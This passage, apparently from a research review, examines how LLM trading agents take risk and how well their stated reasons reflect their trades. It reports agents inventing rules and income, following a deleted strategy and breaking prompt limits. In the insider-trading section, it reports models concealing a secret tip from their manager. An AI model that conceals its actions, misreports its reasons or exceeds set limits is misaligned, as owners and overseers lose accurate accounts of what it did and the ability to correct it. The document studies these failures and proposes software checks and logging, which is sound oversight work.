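Chance could explain many of the differences in drawdown. The study gives two results for Gemini with true reports, apparently under the same conditions. One account lost 30.8%, with a drawdown of 34.4%, and the other lost 19.9%, with a drawdown of 27.1%. Intended exposure differed much less, at 0.61 and 0.64.

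A further experiment gave three models false reports of serious problems, including repeated rule violations and rejected orders. Late intended exposure fell from 0.64 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.99 to 0.89 for Claude. It fell from 0.94 to 0.90 for GPT-5.5, but it was also 0.90 in the other test with true reports, so the false reports had no clear effect on that model. Some caution was reasonable, because the accounts with true reports were also losing money and the software often cut their orders, although the study treats the reductions as unjustified. The experiment shows that an agent can become more cautious because of a report it has not checked against its account.

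### Sensible reasons for a concentrated portfolio

In another TradeArena test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose weights for 51 US stocks once an hour, for 40 decisions. At one point, GPT-5.5 requested a combined 160% of the account in Alphabet's two share classes, GOOGL and GOOG, whose returns had a correlation of 0.994. Gemini requested 100% in the same pair. The risk software reduced both requests to less than 10%.

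The models justified such choices with the recent momentum or prospects of individual stocks, and rarely mentioned diversification or how the stocks moved together. A reviewer who read the reasons one at a time could find each plausible and still miss that the two positions were almost the same bet.

The study also checked whether orders were riskier when the models made unsupported claims. A program flagged statements such as references to news that was not in the prompt. For one model, the software intervened in 83% of decisions with high scores for unsupported claims and 91% of the rest. The other model had only three high-scoring decisions, too few for a comparison. Because these percentages count the software's interventions, they can't be explained by the study's suggestion that the software hid a link by filtering out bad orders.

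Researchers have also claimed that agents' written plans become less varied before large losses. They converted the plans into numerical vectors and compared the four steps before each loss with normal periods. Variety was lower before 97% of 200 losses. But they identified the losses afterwards, and plans from four consecutive steps are likely to resemble one another anyway. They would need to compare these periods with random four-step periods before anyone could use the pattern as an early warning.

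### Invented and outdated reasons

In tests before the launch of DX Terminal Pro, the memecoin fleet, agents cited rules that did not exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", in 57% of sell decisions. The rate fell to 3% after Barton and colleagues removed legal-sounding language from the prompt, told the agents that past decisions were not precedents and banned invented rules. The rate measures the agents' explanations, so some agents may have stopped mentioning such rules without changing how they traded.

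Agents continued to invent claims in live trading, in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later, and in 41% to 54% of decisions not to trade. In DXAP, agents claimed to have earned funding payments, although the simulation never paid any. Traders on the real exchange can receive such payments, so a reviewer who didn't know how the simulation worked might well believe the claim. An agent that counts on this imaginary income may also keep a losing position for longer.

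Old instructions can keep influencing an agent through its memory. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that the user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. In this case the stated strategy probably did guide the trades, and reading the agent's explanations revealed a fault that the orders alone would not have identified.

Barton and colleagues also found that agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less, with a rank correlation of −0.20. This does not prove that writing to memory lowered earnings, since agents that traded more may have both written more notes and paid more fees.

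### Reasons that leave something out

An agent's explanation of a trade can be accurate about the market and still omit what determined the trade. In DXRG's MEMEbench experiment, the models that favored coins with animal names cited market data in their explanations. The test covered 383 names and 18,560 model calls. Because the researchers switched the names, it provides strong evidence that the names influenced the choices.

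How often agents mention a risk also depends on the prompt's layout. Barton and colleagues moved one sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%, with the model, wording and market unchanged. The number of references to fees would therefore be a poor measure of how much weight a model gives to costs in general.

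Some of the agents' statements match their behavior. In the experimental markets of Ouyang and Sui, agents that forecast higher returns bought more shares. Lee and colleagues found that models used language typical of gambling fallacies in the same conditions that led them to take high risks. But better-looking reasoning does not necessarily improve results. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) reports that long debates between agents could reduce returns even when the agents' reasoning received the highest quality score, because the agents gradually came to agree with each other.

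### The insider-trading experiment

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested whether a model under pressure would misreport the reason for a trade. GPT-4 played an investment manager in a simulated company and received an inside tip. It traded on the tip and then concealed this from its manager, although its prompt contained no instruction to lie. According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), the probability of making the trade changed substantially with the instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging insider trading.

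Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, rebuilt the scenario with two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In it, an automated trader had already used a secret merger tip, and the model had to say whether it had received non-public information. Models choose words partly at random, and one false answer does not prove that a model preferred to lie, so Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favored the false answer before software selected a word.

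The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager did not already know about the tip. The difference was much larger with positively framed questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than with negatively framed ones (8 and 1).

The models also concealed the tip less readily when the prompt gave a reason to hide it but didn't say how. One prompt set the goal of protecting the trade's gains and warned that admitting the source would reverse the trade. Adding an instruction to credit public analysis and omit the source increased the preference for concealment by another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

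These results show that what the reader already knows can affect an agent's account of a trade. An overseer therefore needs access to the underlying records and should not rely on the agent's report alone. The results do not show how often newer models would make an insider trade, because the trade had already happened when the test began.

An explanation can also be wrong without any attempt to deceive. Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across the options, because they had never made a choice. Once a choice was in the conversation, the models' explanations matched it. A trading agent asked the next day why it used 20x leverage may likewise give a plausible reason based on the account record, especially if the harness does not save its earlier reasoning.

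### What a reviewer can infer from a trace

Reasoning traces are most useful for finding errors that a reviewer can check against the prompt, such as when an agent reads prices in the wrong order, cites a deleted strategy or miscalculates a profit target. The reviewer needs the agent's complete text, but DXRG once analyzed only the last message in turns that had five.

Agents' claims about completed actions need to be checked against exchange records. In one DXRG test, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the system reported that the messages had been delivered. An agent could honestly write that it had placed a stop-loss when no such order existed. Barton and colleagues therefore do not judge experiments by agents' reports of profits or success.

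An agent's stated reason for a trade is a hypothesis about why it traded. Researchers can test it by rerunning the same situation with only the cited fact changed. If Claude's stated reason for buying bitcoin is a momentum indicator, they can reverse the indicator and see whether the order changes. They need to run both versions many times, because some models make different choices in identical situations.

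Cautious language and a low confidence score are not evidence that an agent's position is small. The reviewer has to calculate the total exposure from the orders and the account balance, and then how much the account would lose if all the positions fell sharply at once.

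## Limiting the risk: instructions, information and order rules

Someone who finds an agent's exposure too high can change the instructions in the prompt, the information the model sees or the rules that software applies to its orders. Researchers have tried all three, mostly in simulated accounts. Instructions change what agents do, but not reliably. An agent that lacks information about its own account can take much more risk. Order rules can still work when the model makes a mistake. In the best available estimate, they reduced losses but did not make the agents profitable.

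### Assigned risk profiles

The simplest instruction describes the kind of investor an agent should be. In *FinMem*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave an early stock-trading agent a risk-seeking, risk-averse or self-adaptive profile. With the self-adaptive profile, the agent became risk-averse when its return over a short period, such as three days, fell below zero, and risk-seeking again when the return recovered.

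On Tesla stock between June and December 2022, the maximum drawdown was 45.0% with the risk-seeking profile, 16.0% with the risk-averse profile and 12.6% with the self-adaptive one, compared with 67.3% for holding the stock throughout. The profile clearly affected how the agent traded, but this was one stock in a falling market, where any agent that often stayed out of the market would compare well with holding the stock. The self-adaptive agent gained 54.7% while both of the profiles it switched between lost money, so its result depended heavily on when it switched. The training data for the model, GPT-4 Turbo, probably included data from 2022.

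Similar risk profiles may not produce different behavior. In *AlphaAgents* (2025), a system that selects stocks, a risk-averse prompt could turn a "buy" into a "sell", but a risk-seeking prompt gave almost the same output as a risk-neutral one. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, however, the same three attitudes produced clearly different questionnaire scores of about 10, 20 and the high 30s. A user who tests a profile by asking the model questions may therefore see a difference that disappears when the model has to choose stocks.

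### Do agents keep to their profile?

*FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models over 200 simulated days of trading one invented asset. Each agent's system message included a profile that called for keeping 100%, 50% or 20% of the account in cash. Half the runs also repeated the profile's main instruction after each day's market data.

In a simulated crash, the average maximum drawdown fell from 26.2% without the reminder to 22.9% with it. In a flat market, the share of money agents held in cash rose from 35.6% to 49.4%, closer to the average target of 56.7%. Reminders brought the most cautious profile closer to its target in 17 of 18 models, and five models then kept to it perfectly. But they moved the growth profile further from its target in 16 of the 18. Safder and colleagues think that repeating an instruction to trade decisively made the growth agents trade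 when there was nothing to trade on.

They argue that the profile gradually loses influence as market data accumulates, and they point out that the drawdown gap in the crash was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the simulation as in the first. However, they also describe the agent without reminders as stateless, meaning that it saw only its profile and the current day's data, so it had no growing conversation in which to lose track of its profile. The gap could also have grown because drawdown accumulates and the crash came after a calm start. The experiment supports repeating a cautious instruction close to the decision, but it does not show that agents forget their instructions over time.

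Exact limits in a prompt are also unreliable. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models hard trading rules and softer preferences, and told them the hard rules had priority. The agents traded cryptocurrencies and US stocks in paper accounts from 13 April to 13 May 2026, deciding every four hours. A program then checked their decisions against the rules.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate on the hard rules, at 89%, and Qwen3-Max the lowest, at 61%. If these rates apply to whole decisions, even Gemini broke a hard rule about 20 times in 180 decisions. These violations were hardly visible in the account results. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both returned between 5.7% and 5.8%, although their pass rates were 68% and 88%, respectively.

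Agents, especially GPT-5.4 and Qwen, repeatedly had trouble with the limit on a single asset's share of the account. They often had the rule right but miscalculated the position after the trade, which a few lines of software would calculate correctly every time. Suppose the limit is 25% and a $10,000 account already holds $2,000 of a stock. Buying another $1,000 brings the holding to 30%, but an agent that checks only the new order calculates 10% and approves it.

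### Risk reviewers and warning signals

Another early idea was to have a second model role review risk. *TradingAgents* (2024) describes a simulated trading firm with a dedicated risk team, and reports better returns and risk management than simpler trading methods. But the firm differs from those methods in many ways besides having a risk team, so the comparison cannot isolate what the team contributed.

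Later tests that come closer to isolating the effect of a separate reviewer are less encouraging. The risk manager that Li and colleagues dropped from TrustTrade had behaved much like the trader role before it, and drawdowns had already fallen markedly when the trader took over from the analysts. Zhao and colleagues replaced a single agent with a manager and several specialists, including a critic. Maximum drawdown rose by 0.25 to 2.85 percentage points in all four models they tested, although three of the models earned more. A reviewer that runs on the same model and reads the same data may repeat the trader's mistakes.

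Risk modules can also reduce returns sharply. In *TradingGroup* (2025), adding a risk-management module and an agent that sets the trading style cut the return on Tesla by 77%, though it also reduced volatility and drawdown. Investing 23% of the money in the original strategy and keeping the rest in cash would have cut the return by the same 77% and the drawdown by roughly as much. The modules are worth having only if they cut the drawdown by more than this simpler approach would.

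FinCon, another multi-agent system from 2024, used a tail-risk signal. Such signals typically track the average loss on an account's worst days and alert the agent when it grows. They can help when an agent is already losing heavily, but they are weak against tail-loading. A strategy that gains 0.1% a day for 30 days has no losing days to average, even if it could lose 9.9% tomorrow. Detecting that risk requires examining the positions the agent holds.

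### Owners who gave concrete instructions

In the memecoin contest DX Terminal Pro, DXRG found that owners who wrote concrete instructions did better, but its two papers describe this result differently. According to the later paper, vaults whose owners gave specific figures made a profit 4.2 times as often as the median vault. In the original analysis, Barton and colleagues compared owners who specified exit conditions or parameter changes with owners who asked their agents to outperform or pick winners.

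The original comparison, between owners who gave concrete instructions and those who made vague requests, is more plausible. Across the contest, 16.2% of vaults made a profit, and 4.2 times that would be 68%, but the highest rate DXRG gives for any active group is 41%. That group was 87 owners who never used the chat and set up their agents only through sliders and strategy forms. If at most 41% of the owners with concrete instructions made a profit, and that rate was 4.2 times the rate for owners with vague requests, then at most about 10% of the latter did.

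Owners chose how to write their instructions, so the difference may reflect their experience or the attention they paid to their vaults. Results could also have influenced the instructions. An owner whose vault has doubled has a reason to write "sell half if it falls 20%", while one who has lost most of the money may ask the agent to find a winner. The measure is also profit, which does not show whether the agents with concrete instructions took less risk.

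Precise numbers in a prompt can also backfire. Before the launch, DXRG tried telling agents to watch without trading in at least a set share of turns, which depended on the activity slider. The agents treated these minimums as targets, and those on the highest activity setting traded in 8.3% of turns, less than the 10.7% on the middle setting. Replacing the numbers with comparative wording restored the intended order. In tests on DXRG's later fleet, Barton and colleagues found that a prompt with general advice to hold back had the strongest positive result of any template change, but they call this provisional. A numeric limit that must hold belongs in software, because an agent may treat a number in its prompt as a target.

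### Hiding information from the agent

*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents use information by removing parts of their prompt. Three models traded options that expired the same day in a replay of the 2025 options market. Each model traded 24 matched cases with the full prompt and again with one part missing. The figures are averages across the models.

| Removed from the prompt | Filled orders per session | Sessions without a trade | Maximum drawdown |
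|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.5 | 0% | 4.4% |
| The agent's own portfolio | 16.1 | 0% | 12.4% |
| Written task rules | 30.7 | 0% | 4.5% |
| Greeks and price data over several time spans | 4.4 | 47.2% | 1.0% |

When agents could not see their own portfolio, they made about half as many trades, but their average drawdown almost tripled, and it rose in each of the three models. Without this information, an agent can't determine whether a new order adds to an existing bet or reduces it, and may overlook a losing position it needs to close. This is probably why losses deepened even though the agents traded less, but the experiment did not test this directly. Memory of 2025 can't easily explain the difference, because the same models traded the same sessions in both versions.

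Average returns, however, were 2.4 percentage points higher without the portfolio, although the median return fell in all three models and none of the effects on returns was statistically significant. A few large gains can raise an option buyer's average return. In the full tests with eight models, which also covered bets on company earnings, Luo and colleagues counted 38 unusually large gains and five unusually large losses. The typical session lost money, so the pattern was lottery-like, the opposite of tail-loading.

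Removing the written task rules hardly changed the drawdown. Those rules may have been redundant, because LiveOption's software already checks margin, position limits and the validity of each contract. Written rules might still help in a harness without such checks.

### Why inactivity is not risk control

The Greeks measure how much an option's value changes with the price of the underlying stock, the passage of time and expected volatility. When Luo and colleagues removed them along with some of the price data, the agents mostly stopped trading. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, made no trades in 95.8% of sessions. The drawdown fell to 1.0%, the lowest in the table, but this doesn't show that the agents managed risk better, because an account that makes no trades has no drawdown.

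If the average counts those inactive sessions as zeros, the drawdown in sessions with at least one trade was about 1.9%. The active sessions had around eight filled orders each, compared with 29.5 under the full prompt. The number of trades fell proportionally more than the drawdown, so there is no sign that individual trades became safer.

Risk control should let an agent carry out its task with smaller losses. An owner who just wants less trading can get it more easily by giving the agent less money. If the task is to buy put options that protect a portfolio of shares, an inactive agent has no drawdown on its options but leaves the shares unprotected. Inactivity caused by missing data may also end suddenly when the data returns. Tests of a safety measure should therefore report the agent's trading frequency and exposure as well as its drawdown.

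Adding information has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues let agents save and retrieve lessons from earlier decisions, average losses in bad periods shrank for all five models and maximum drawdown improved for four. The number of lessons stored did not predict the benefit. Grok stored 12 and reduced its drawdown by 3.3 percentage points, while Gemini stored 93 and reduced it by 0.06. Each comparison covers one pair of accounts over one month, so luck could explain much of these differences. Memory can also preserve instructions that the owner has deleted. Even false information can make an agent more cautious, as the placebo reports in TradeArena showed.

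### A stop and a target in the same order

An order rule can fix the exits before a trade begins. Suppose an agent with a $10,000 account buys $5,000 of a coin at $100 with 5x leverage and isolated margin, which requires $1,000 of collateral. The same order includes a stop at $98 (2% down) and a target at $104 (4% up). Software closes the position at a loss of $100, or 1% of the account, if the price reaches $98 first, and at a gain of $200 if it reaches $104 first. Without these exits, the agent has to decide at every call whether to sell, and a fall to about $80 would lead to liquidation and cost nearly all of the $1,000.

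This rule limits the loss but does not create a profit. If the price moves at random with no trend, it reaches the target before the stop one time in three, because the target is twice as far away. The average profit before fees is therefore zero (one third of $200 minus two thirds of $100). Fees of 5.5 bp to open and 5.5 bp to close turn this into an average loss of about $5.50, or 11 bp of the position.

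Barton and colleagues estimated how 16 exit rules would have changed the results of DXAP, their fleet of agents trading perpetual futures. A rule with a 2% stop-loss and a 4% profit target would have improved the average result by 39.0 bp per position (interval 21.3 to 56.5), or $19.50 on a $5,000 position. About 60% of this improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation, where the rule would have saved an average of 717 bp. Without those positions, the improvement would have been 16.6 bp (interval 2.1 to 30.8).

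The saving also suggests that the liquidated positions had about 10x leverage, twice the fleet's median. If the rule closed them all at the 2% stop, they must have lost about 9% of their notional without it, which is roughly the loss at which DXRG's simulation liquidates a position with 10x leverage.

Eleven of the 16 rules improved results by a statistically clear margin, but none made the average position profitable. Under the best rule, the average position still lost 9.5 bp (interval −25.1 to +8.2), close to the 11 bp that random trades would lose in fees. Exit rules can prevent the largest losses, but the agents would still need to choose better trades to make money.

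Barton and colleagues also argue that agents fail to take profits within their reach. Of all positions, 43.2% were at least 3% ahead at some point within 24 hours, and about half of those closed at a loss. But if prices had moved at random with the volatility of the fleet's six groups, about 42% of positions would have reached that level in the same time. The 43.2% figure is therefore weak evidence that agents missed gains they could have predicted.

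### What could go wrong with the stop

DXRG calls the comparison paired, which suggests that it recalculated the results of positions the agents had already taken. A recalculation leaves out what agents do after a stop closes a position. An agent may buy the same coin again at its next call, pay the fees again and hit another stop.

Most of the fills were simulated and had no slippage. Once the price reaches a typical stop, the stop becomes an ordinary order to sell at whatever price is available. If the coin in the example drops straight from $99 to $93, the stop at $98 sells at about $93, and the loss is $350 instead of $100. Extra slippage averaging 39 bp per position would cancel DXRG's estimated gain. The danger grows with leverage. On an asset where a 20x position reaches liquidation after a 2.6% fall, a 2% stop leaves a margin of only 0.6 percentage points, and a sudden drop can skip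 that margin.

The simulation's lenient liquidation rule causes an error in the opposite direction, because a stop might prevent more liquidations in live trading. Only a test with real orders could show which error is larger.

Like the fleet's leverage, a fixed 2% stop also does not adjust for volatility. In the calmest sixth of positions, 2% was about six and a half times an ordinary hourly move, while in the most volatile sixth it was barely larger than one such move. Widening the stops in the most volatile quarter made results worse by 68.9 bp (interval 17.0 to 115.5). A wider stop risks more money on a position of the same size, so the position would have to shrink as the stop widens. DXRG did not report a test of wider stops with smaller positions.

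Barton and colleagues propose a single order that opens a position and sets its exits together, so that the position does not open if the exits cannot be set. The aim is to prevent a repeat of the error that left 24 of 35 new positions unprotected. They consider this order the most valuable change they could make.

### Turning a mandate into limits

Order rules can also limit what an agent holds. *OpenPM* (2026), a test system for portfolio agents, converts a written mandate into numerical limits before trading begins. A conservative mandate allows at most 5% of the account in any one stock and keeps 10% in cash, while an aggressive one allows 25% per stock. If the owner describes the mandate in free text, a language model translates it once, and software then enforces those limits.

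The agent then doesn't have to reinterpret "conservative" at every decision, but the translation can still be wrong. OpenPM replaces an unclear or contradictory mandate with its balanced setting, which allows twice as much per stock as the conservative one. For an owner's real money, the conservative setting would be a safer default. Limits per stock also don't prevent correlated losses, because 18 technology stocks at 5% each satisfy the conservative mandate and can still fall together.

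DX Terminal Pro used controls outside the model to limit trade size and slippage, and its agents had no permission to withdraw money or change their own settings. These rules limit the damage from a single faulty order, but an agent that may spend only 5% of its money at a time can still invest most of it through repeated purchases. Despite the rules, the median vault lost about half its stake. An agent therefore needs a limit on its whole account as well as on each order.

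### A procedure for deploying an agent

The prompt should show the agent its open positions and account value at every call, a practice the *LiveOption* result supports. Software outside the model should then carry out the following steps.

1. Cap effective leverage across the whole account. An owner who accepts a 20% loss if every asset falls 40% together should set the cap at 0.5x. This step is inferred from the arithmetic of leverage, since the experiments described here did not compare identical agents with and without such a cap. The more defensive prompt in Alpha Arena went with smaller losses while average leverage barely changed, so a cap on chosen leverage alone could miss most of the risk.

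2. Scale position size to volatility. If an ordinary daily move should cost no more than $50, the largest position is $50 divided by the asset's daily volatility, which gives $1,250 at 4% and $625 at 8%. The cap from the first step still applies when markets are calm. DXRG's records show that agents did not make this adjustment themselves, but the benefit of imposing it is inferred.

3. Attach the stop and the target to the opening order, and reject the order if either fails. This step has direct evidence in DXRG's estimate of 39 bp per position, though mostly from simulated fills. The position should still be small enough for the account to survive a stop that sells far below its price.

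4. Check each order against the account as it would look after the trade, including total exposure, the share in each asset and the loss if related assets fall together. The evidence is partial. Zhao and colleagues showed that models get this calculation wrong, and Luo and colleagues recommend checking every order before execution, but neither group measured how much such a check reduces losses. It should block orders that add risk and always let through those that only reduce it, or it could trap an agent in a position that has grown too large.

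5. Log the state behind each order: the full prompt, the model and settings in use, the account, the agent's order, the result of the check and the exchange's confirmation. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, includes audit logs among the standard controls, alongside exposure limits and emergency trading halts. DXRG's logs exposed missing stops and a deleted strategy that was still in use, which is evidence that logging helps find faults. That it also reduces losses is inferred, and depends on someone reading the log and pausing the agent when an order has no matching stop on the exchange.
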